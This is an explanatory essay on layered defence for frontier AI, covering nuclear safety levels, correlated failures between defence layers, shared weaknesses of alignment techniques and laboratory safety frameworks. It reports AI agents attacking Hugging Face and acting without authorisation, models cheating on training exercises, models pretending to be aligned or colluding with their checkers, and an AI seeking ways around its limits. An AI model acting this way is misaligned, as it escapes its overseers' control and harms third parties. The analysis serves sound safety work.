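# Layered defences for frontier AI: laboratories, governments, independent evaluators, infrastructure operators and civil society

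## What layered defence means and who takes part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. Defence in depth means relying on several layers of protection so that one failure does not by itself lead to disaster. A layer is any group or measure that can stop or limit a harm after another has failed to. Five groups can supply these layers: the laboratories that build the systems, governments, independent evaluators who test the systems or check the laboratories' claims, the operators of essential services such as power and hospitals, and civil society, which includes journalists, campaigners and whistleblowers.

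The layers must deal with three kinds of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage, for instance to write malicious code or to get help with a biological weapon. In a control incident, an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The third kind occurs when an essential service, such as a hospital or a bank, fails because an AI service it depends on stops working or gives wrong results. This can happen without a malicious user or a system that oversteps its limits.

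In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the field a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from AI spreading widely through society and the economy. Control incidents fall under malfunctions. The failure of an AI on which services depend falls under both malfunctions and systemic risks, since a malfunction starts it and wide adoption determines how far it reaches. They reserve the phrase "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. A control incident is much less serious, since the operator may still be able to shut the system down.

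### Depth and redundancy

A nuclear power plant with two identical cooling pumps has redundancy. If one pump burns out, the other takes over, but the spare doesn't help if a pipe breaks. Depth comes from adding safeguards that do different jobs at different points in an accident, such as a building that contains radioactive steam or a plan to evacuate the town.

Redundancy is easy to confuse with defence in depth, because a row of similar barriers looks deep. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* discusses the successive physical barriers around a nuclear site. These barriers all detect or delay an intruder, and they are of little use unless somebody then responds. Adding more of them provides useful redundancy in detection and delay, but does not give the site as a whole defence in depth.

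The same test works for AI. Suppose a laboratory screens a chatbot's answers with a filter for weapons information, then adds a second filter of the same kind. Fewer dangerous answers may get out, but both filters do the same job at the same moment. A company that checks its synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences does a different job, later and with different staff. So does a health service that stocks vaccines. Someone who got past both filters would still have to get past the DNA company's checks.

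Writers on AI use "layered defence", or "defence in depth", in a narrow and a wide sense, sometimes in the same document. In one section, Bengio and colleagues illustrate defence in depth with a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and monitors, all of which can be part of one company's product. In another, they use it to mean technical, organisational and societal measures throughout development and deployment. The wide sense calls for laboratories, governments, independent evaluators, infrastructure operators and civil society to take part.

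### Levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers worked out layered defence in the most detail. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017) dates its arrival in their field to the 1960s and early 1970s. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes its later history. Engineers began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. They then added levels of protection for the barriers, initially three: cautious design, control systems that catch abnormal operation, and safety equipment for the accidents the designers had foreseen.

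Later levels owe much to accidents. After the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in the United States melted in 1979, researchers studied how severe accidents unfold. They found that in most cases a substantial period passes between the first fault and the point at which nobody can prevent damage to the core. Staff can use that time, provided they have prepared for it. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 drew attention to the regulator, to safety culture and to emergency planning outside the plant. By 1996 the scheme had five levels:

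1. Prevent abnormal operation and failures, through cautious design and high quality in construction and operation.
2. Control abnormal operation and detect failures, through protection systems and surveillance.
3. Control the accidents for which the designers planned, through engineered safety features and accident procedures.
4. Control severe conditions beyond those plans, and limit their consequences.
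5. Reduce the radiological harm of a large release, through emergency response off the site.

The IAEA group attached three conditions that matter as much as the list itself. Prevention has priority, because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, and measures to rescue it are less predictable than measures to keep it in that state. The levels should be independent of one another. Having the other levels in place does not justify running a plant while one is missing. This last condition forbids a tempting misuse of layering, which is to neglect one layer because there are others.

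Sometimes independent levels are not feasible. The group's example is the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, for which engineers rely on the choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra safety margins. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) faces a comparable difficulty. Anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them, so much depends on the decision to publish.

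It is debatable whether the nuclear record vindicates defence in depth. Veneau and colleagues argue that the 2011 Fukushima accident raised many questions but confirmed the merits of the approach. They were engineers at EDF, a French utility that runs reactors, so their verdict may deserve somewhat less weight.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that open, close and move. A hazard that gets through one slice usually hits the next, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice briefly line up.

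Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes people make at the point of action, from latent failures, the conditions that lie dormant in an organisation until they contribute to an accident. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug commits an active failure. The latent failure may be that the pharmacy has for months stored two drugs in near-identical packaging side by side. An AI laboratory could have the same pattern if somebody left a test environment connected to the internet and a colleague started a risky test in it months later. Disciplining the colleague would leave the environment connected.

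*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model's development over about ten years. John Wreathall influenced it directly, and it took shape during a lively debate among accident researchers such as Charles Perrow and Jens Rasmussen. The model then spread widely, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) quotes the safety expert Ron Westrum recalling a conference at which six speakers in a row showed the diagram.

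Perneger also identifies the feature of Reason's model that fits AI least well, which is that the holes line up by chance rather than through deliberate action. That suits medical errors or an AI outage at a hospital, but it suits misuse poorly. A person who wants a forbidden answer tries one approach after another until something gets through, then does the same with the next layer. The same goes for a control incident in which an AI system searches persistently for a way around its limits. How often a layer fails in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well it will hold against that kind of search.

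### Prevention, response and resilience

Reason's picture contains no numbers. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, supply a simple way of putting them in. They ask how an event could end in human extinction, and they distinguish three layers that stand in its way. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response keeps a catastrophe from growing into a global one, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everybody or ruling out recovery. For a given risk, the probability of extinction is

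p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it gets past response once it has got past prevention, and e the chance that it gets past resilience once it has got past both. The multiplication is exact because g and e are conditional on the failures before them; a guess at how well each layer works by itself cannot simply stand in for them.

With invented figures of 10% for c, 20% for g and 5% for e, p is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves p. Equal cuts in percentage points have very different effects, though. Cutting five points from c halves p, cutting five from g reduces it by a quarter, and cutting five from e eliminates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare how many times they could halve each factor with the resources they have.

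That advice does not always mean spreading the money. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 100% and very hard to lower. It therefore makes sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and little on the stage between. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, diminishing returns make it worthwhile to fund all three, but only if the total budget is fairly large. A small budget may run out before it has paid for all the cheapest improvements to a single layer.

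The scheme also applies to disasters well short of extinction if e stands for the chance that a large harm becomes a lasting one. Its classification of risks by origin applies too. Misuse is what the paper calls a malicious risk. A control incident is an accident if the developers foresaw the possibility, and an "unseen" risk if they did not. The distinction matters in practice because a laboratory can write a procedure for an accident it has imagined, but it needs research and general caution for unseen risks.

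One of the paper's five worked examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class the growth of that disaster as "leverage", meaning that it scales up in very few steps and leaves few chances to respond. They class its final stage as "agency", because a deliberate actor can anticipate the survivors' plans. Such a case would strain both response and resilience, so defence would depend mostly on prevention. They present the example as speculative. They also say that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers, such as when a travel restriction slows a pandemic but also slows research on a treatment.

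### Layers around an AI system

The case for layered defence in AI starts from the weakness of single safeguards. The second update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, based on developers' figures for models released up to July 2025. The success rate had been falling, but it was still too high for any developer to base a safety claim on one such safeguard.

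The update arranges the layers by when they act. During training, developers try to keep a model from acquiring dangerous abilities, or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Filters and similar controls come next, when the model goes into a product. Once people are using it, monitoring tools help detect misuse and trace what the system has produced. The final layer is society's ability to resist a harm, recover from it or adapt.

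In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues compare layered defence to protection against infection, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some cases through but together cut the risk substantially. They add that some controls will not involve the model, such as restrictions on the reagents needed for a biological attack.

They also give societal resilience, the outermost layer, its own section and divide it into four functions. In an AI-enabled cyberattack on an essential service, for example, multi-factor login makes the break-in less likely (resist), and cutting the infected part of the network off from the rest keeps critical operations running (absorb). Offline backups let staff rebuild the damaged systems (recover), and incident reports help others close the same gap (adapt). Bengio and colleagues thus use "resilience" more broadly than Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg,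 who would class multi-factor login as prevention.

Essential services also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened relatively quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well the measures in this outermost layer work against harms from AI, and their examples draw on precedents from other fields. They also warn that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as job losses. On this view, it clearly applies to misuse and control incidents, but less clearly to society's dependence on AI services.

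### The five groups

The nuclear industry also offers a precedent for who should carry out these measures. INSAG-27, a report the IAEA published in 2017, extends defence in depth from equipment to institutions and names three that keep a plant safe: a strong licensee (the company that runs the plant), a strong regulator and a strong set of stakeholders. The IAEA counts local communities, the media, civil society and anyone else with an interest in a nuclear programme as stakeholders. The parallel with AI is loose, since a nuclear operator works under a licence, while in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues described risk management by AI companies as still largely voluntary.

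For frontier AI it makes sense to split the institutions more finely, because evaluators and infrastructure operators see and do quite different things.

| Group | What it can see | What it can do | When it mainly acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Training data, internal tests, use of their own services | Shape training, add safeguards, restrict access, delay or withdraw a model | Before training, before release, during use |
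| Governments | What the law obliges others to report; intelligence | Forbid conduct, impose duties, punish, lead an emergency response | Before training (by setting rules); after harm |
| Independent evaluators | The models, documents and staff to which they have access | Test models, check safety claims, warn | Before release; sometimes during use |
| Critical infrastructure operators | Faults and attacks in their own systems | Isolate systems, switch to a fallback, restore service | During use; after harm |
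| Civil society | Effects on the public; what insiders disclose | Investigate, publicise, campaign, go to court | During use; after harm |

The last column shows when each group usually acts, but some work can or must start earlier. A hospital that switches to a fallback (a prepared way to keep the service going without the failed system) must have built and rehearsed it long before. Campaigners can press for a law before anyone trains the model it would cover. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems and staff, can start earlier than one who receives a finished model.

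State testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, count as evaluators even though they belong to governments, because their work is testing. The government row covers the power to make and enforce law. A ministry that receives a worrying result from its own institute still has to decide how to respond.

The group that sees a danger is often not the one that can act on it. A laboratory might notice in its logs that a model is misbehaving while a hospital that uses the same model notices nothing. Only the hospital can move its patients' records to another system, so someone has to warn it. A hand-off is the transfer of a warning, evidence or authority from one layer to another. The five groups form a layered defence only to the extent that hand-offs between them work.

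## Why several layers can fail together

If each of five layers misses one danger in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one danger in 100,000 gets past all five. That is much of the appeal of layered defence. But the figure assumes that the failures are unrelated, which is often false. Software engineers have studied this assumption most closely, because they can run a program a million times and count how often it fails.

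### What independence means

Let A be the event that a laboratory's filter lets a dangerous request through, and B the event that a later check on the same user misses the danger. A and B are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. If A and B are independent, the probability that both happen is P(A) × P(B).

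When the events are not independent, the product needs a correction:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The correction comes from the definition of covariance. If we score each layer 1 when it fails and 0 when it holds, the two layers' average scores are P(A fails) and P(B fails). The product of their scores is 1 only when both fail, so the average product is P(both fail). The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, or P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails).

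Suppose two layers each fail in 10% of cases. If their failures have zero covariance, both fail together in 1% of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, they fail together in 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. If they never fail on the same case, the covariance is -0.01 and nothing gets past both.

People also use "independent" more loosely, for teams that work apart. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) object to this usage in *Modelling software design diversity*, because two teams can have no contact and still produce programs that fail together. Similarly, an independent AI evaluator belongs to a different organisation from the laboratory, which helps it to be candid, but it may still miss the dangers that the laboratory misses.

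### Easy and hard cases

Aircraft makers and railways sometimes guard against software errors with N-version programming. Several teams write a program for the same job, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why the versions tend to fail together even when the teams never meet.

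Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For a given input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would get x wrong, so that a high θ marks a hard input. Now pick two programs at random. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², and averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of spread. E[θ] is the failure rate of a typical single program, so the first term is what independence would predict. The variance plays the part of the covariance in the general formula. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that arises is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

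An example with two coins shows how shared conditions can make failures coincide. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, under another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is half of 16% plus half of 36%, or 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but they match slightly more often than independent coins would because the same condition applies to both.

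When the target failure rate is very low, even a small variation in difficulty between inputs can matter a lot. In one invented example, Eckhardt and Lee took programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion runs. With a plausible-looking spread of difficulty, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs. On an input that most programmers get wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

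The formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool of programmers and methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller modelled versions built with different methods, each with its own pattern of hard inputs, and showed that this lowers the probability of joint failure. A covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance in the formula. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, that covariance can be negative, so that the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, although a negative value seems unlikely in practice.

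This is a reason to choose AI defences that are likely to fail on different cases. A chatbot filter has to infer a user's purpose from words, while a company that sells synthetic DNA sees the sequence ordered. The company may therefore easily recognise a harmful request that the filter has trouble classifying.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and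 compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

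About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four programmers made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is safe in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. That mistake caused joint failures on only eight tests, because it rarely affected their programs on the same test. A shared weakness therefore makes joint failure more likely, but how much more likely depends on whether the same cases trigger it.

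Programmers with different backgrounds still made some of the same mistakes. Programs from the two universities failed together, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, which is close to what Eckhardt and Lee had assumed.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The two researchers claimed only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. The record up to 2001 fits that claim. Littlewood and colleagues knew of several safety-critical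 systems with diverse software, and of no catastrophic failure traced to a design fault in it. They considered this weak evidence because companies had published little data.

### Five layers with the same hard cases

In an invented example, five layers of defence against a dangerous use of AI each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in 0.001% of cases (0.1⁵).

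Now suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. Each layer fails in 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is still 10%, because 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10. Within each group of cases the failures are independent, so the layers have nothing in common except what they find difficult. All five now fail together with probability

0.9 × 0.05⁵ + 0.1 × 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.0050

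or about 0.5%, some 500 times as often as under independence.

| Number of layers | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.675% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.916% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.503% |

If layers failed independently, each new one would cut the risk to a tenth, but when the same cases are hard for all of them, the later layers cut it only by about half. Almost everything that gets past four layers is a hard case, and the fifth layer fails in 55% of those. Its average failure rate is only 10% because most cases are easy, and the other layers would have caught those anyway.

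A replacement fifth layer that failed 30% of the time, regardless of the case, would fail three times as often overall as the original. But it would stop 70% of what the other four layers let through, so joint failure would fall to 0.916% × 0.3, or about 0.27%. Even a layer that failed 54% of the time would reduce joint failure slightly more than the original does, as long as its failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the case.

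The same reasoning applies to an evaluator choosing tests. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues found in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining techniques depends on both how well each one works and how far their failures depend on one another. An evaluator with a good test might therefore gain more by adding a mediocre test of a different kind than a second good one of the same kind.

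In the example, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, cases arise at random, but a person intent on misuse looks for the hard ones. If every case is hard, all five layers fail together in 0.55⁵ of cases, or about 5%. This is ten times the rate for cases that arise at random and 5,000 times the rate for independent layers.

Real figures for AI would be much harder to get. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and nobody can run that many trials of a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. People who plan defences against rare disasters therefore have to look for reasons the layers might fail together.

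### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques, the methods developers use or propose to make AI systems behave as intended, would fail together. It first compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail at once in only one in ten billion cases, so they are much safer than the single technique. If they always fail together, their joint failure rate is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

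They then checked seven techniques against seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers do not use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with the systems that are meant to check them.
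- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Main idea | Failure modes that apply, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and the model learns to produce what they prefer | 5 |
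| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
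| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |

The two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three cheapest techniques to adopt, and they share almost all their failure modes. They work on models built in much the same way, and they all need a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. A laboratory that used all three would have less protection than it would from three techniques that failed independently. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes but are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies will pay for them.

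Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not depend on a human judge or on AI systems not colluding. Dangerous generalisation would remain a problem for both. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading model, so the combination remains theoretical.

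Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They assigned the failure modes by argument, and some of the assignments are questionable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they describe it in the text as vulnerable to both. Their counts also give every failure mode equal weight, regardless of likelihood or severity. Two techniques with the same failure mode don't necessarily fail on the same occasion, as the programs that compared cosines showed. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety testing and the role of institutions. Their findings therefore concern overlap inside the laboratory layer, where overlap is likely to be greatest, and don't establish whether laboratories and hospitals fail together.

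### When an extra layer makes things worse

A badly chosen layer can waste money, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that it can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards might make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

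One is common-mode error, in which the added part introduces a fault that can bring down the whole system. Institutional Investor retells two of his examples. An aircraft with extra engines is less likely to lose all its power, but it has more engines that could explode and destroy it. Similarly, a larger guard force is more likely to contain an infiltrator. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty about 18%. A laboratory takes a similar risk when it gives more outsiders access to a model so that they can check it, because a thief could get in through any of their accounts.

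Shirking happens because people, unlike pumps, know when others are doing the same job. A guard who knows that four others are on duty may pay less attention. An evaluator might check a model less thoroughly because the laboratory has already tested it, while the laboratory might have tested it less carefully because it expected an evaluator to check it later.

Overcompensation occurs when extra protection makes an organisation feel safe enough to take more risk. A company might release a more dangerous model because it has added a new filter, cancelling out the safety the filter provided. The nuclear engineers' rule that having other levels of defence never justifies the absence of one guards against much the same temptation.

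Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that planners should not treat guards as technical components that have no effect on each other's performance, and thought this applied to almost any safety-critical staffing decision. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation did not cause a backfire. A simulation like this mainly tests whether an argument is internally consistent, and can't show how often these effects occur at real sites.

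The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine interactive complexity, where the parts affect one another in ways that nobody fully foresees, with tight coupling, where one fault leads to the next before anybody can understand it and step in. His model case was Three Mile Island, where a small local fault combined with the operators' mistaken picture of the plant. A safety device adds another part to a system, with its own faults and false alarms, and it can make the system harder to understand when understanding matters most. For instance, an AI monitor that can shut down other AI systems might cut off a hospital's service by mistake.

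Sagan's and Perrow's arguments both have decent replies. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article in the same journal, probably Sagan's, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Littlewood and colleagues expected diverse software to improve reliability even in systems that already use every other technique, provided that the added complexity does not cancel the gain. That condition concedes Perrow's point but makes it something to check for each new layer. Coupling also varies widely, and even a severe nuclear accident usually leaves staff time to act.

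Perrow's objection seems strongest against layers that are connected to the system they protect and can act on it automatically. It is much weaker against a hospital's paper records, a stock of vaccines or a law against a dangerous use, because these add few new connections. Sagan's worries about shirking and overcompensation still apply to these safeguards, because people can become complacent about them too.

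### Causes that the five groups could share

Yellman divides related failures into two types. In a cascading failure, one part fails and causes another to fail. In a common-external-cause failure, an outside cause disables both parts. Laboratories, governments, evaluators, infrastructure operators and civil society are vulnerable to both types.

The laboratory is often the only source of information about its own models, and before release it may be the only party that knows what a model did in testing. If it overlooks or withholds a serious danger one time in ten, and nobody else has another way to find out, the chance that everyone misses the danger is at least 10%, however many ministries, hospitals and newspapers read its report. Only someone with independent knowledge of the facts can lower that figure, such as an evaluator with enough access to run its own tests, a hospital that records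 its own faults, or an employee who speaks out.

However, separation also has disadvantages. Airbus used diverse software on several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Similarly, evaluators who keep their distance from a laboratory are less likely to adopt its assumptions, but they also know less about its systems.

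AI tools are another possible shared cause. A laboratory might use a model to write code and monitor other models, an evaluator might use the same model to grade test results, and a bank might use it to sort security alerts. A type of attack that the model fails to recognise could then get past all three. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have made it cheap enough to experiment with many versions of the same program. Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, but versions produced this way may not be diverse. In the extreme case where one model makes the same mistakes every time, θ is either 0 or 1 for every input, and fifty versions are no more reliable than one. A second model from another company might help, though two models trained on much the same text may well do badly on the same tasks.

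Groups that look separate can depend on the same funding. If the same few donors support evaluators, academic researchers and campaigners, a change in those donors' priorities could weaken all of them within a year. Evaluators and campaigners may also both neglect a risk that does not interest their donors. Evaluators paid by the laboratories may hesitate to offend their clients.

A single political judgement could weaken four layers at once. A government that fears falling behind a rival country might drop a planned prohibition, cut the budget of its own testing institute, urge laboratories to move faster and excuse hospitals or power companies from paying for fallbacks. Civil society might then be the only group able to object, and only where the press and the courts are free to act.

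The last shared cause is physical suppliers. If an AI system and its fallback run on the same cloud service, an outage of that service will stop both. It may also stop the monitoring tools the operator would have used to find out what was wrong. A long power cut could do this to several organisations at once.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a related argument about society as a whole. If essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions, their failures may become correlated. They add that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery. A health ministry that sets rules for medical AI, for example, might also have to run the emergency response when those rules fail. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how strong such links are. The links through money and politics are just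 as hard to measure, and for now they are plausible mechanisms without known failure rates.

Dependence on the laboratory for information is probably the most serious of these causes, because all four other groups share it and the failure can stay hidden. If a laboratory never runs a test, or withholds the result, the other groups may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. By contrast, a power cut is obvious, and budget cuts usually leave a public record.

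## Safety research and safeguards inside the laboratories

The laboratory layer has three parts. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and restrictions on access, limit what people can do with a model and what the model can do by itself. The third part is the laboratory's decision to stop, by ending a training run, withholding a model from its own staff or cancelling a release.

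OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes alignment as the main protection against model misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Neither helps much if the company ignores bad results, so a lot depends on its willingness to stop.

### What only the laboratory can do

A model in training exists only on computers that the laboratory controls. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text and other data, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the tasks the model attempts. At either stage they can change the data or the scoring, or stop and go back to an earlier saved copy. A government can order a company to do these things, but only the company's engineers can carry them out, and an infrastructure operator such as a hospital may not even know that the training is taking place.

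Early corrections can also do more than late ones. If developers notice that a programming exercise rewards cheating, they can fix it before the model has practised cheating thousands of times. After release, a monitor has to catch each attempt to cheat separately.

A laboratory also has more information about its models than anyone else. When OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors, it offered them saved copies of models, source code, training data and talks with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders normally have none of these. But a company can overlook what is in its own records. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes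 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Safety frameworks, step by step

A safety framework is a laboratory's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical, and the recent case of Astra's skill at cyberattacks shows how it works.

1. **Threat model.** The laboratory describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by finding unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid.
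2. **Capability threshold.** It states what a model would have to be able to do for the threat to be real. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.
3. **Test.** Staff measure whether the model has reached the threshold.
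4. **Required safeguard.** OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.
5. **Decision.** A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

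In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, the highest threshold in the framework. It then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, which delayed a significant number of projects until they could move to safer systems. On 3 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and released it the same day with stronger protections. Reaching the highest threshold therefore triggers more safeguards but does not necessarily prevent release.

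Other laboratories' frameworks follow a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared three companies' policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies called for tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and both before and after release. They also set conditions for halting development if safeguards were not good enough.

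The last two steps leave the most room for judgement. "Sufficiently" is not defined numerically, and the people who decide whether a safeguard is sufficient also run the business. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's plan named internal councils that would approve the response to a warning. Anthropic's provided for escalation to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust chooses some of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. It is the most independent of these bodies, but it still has to rely on what the company's staff tell it.

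### What a safety case adds

A laboratory can satisfy every rule in its framework even if nobody has argued that the system as a whole is safe. For example, if the rules require a monitor and engineers install one that researchers may switch off to speed up an experiment, the company has complied but has little protection.

Safety cases are meant to expose gaps like that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

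A safety case for a training run might claim that the run will not lead to a control incident. That claim could rest on three others: the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, the monitor would catch it if it did, and staff could then stop it in time. Each of these needs its own evidence. The claim about the monitor would have to state that it is always on, which a reader could check by asking for the logs.

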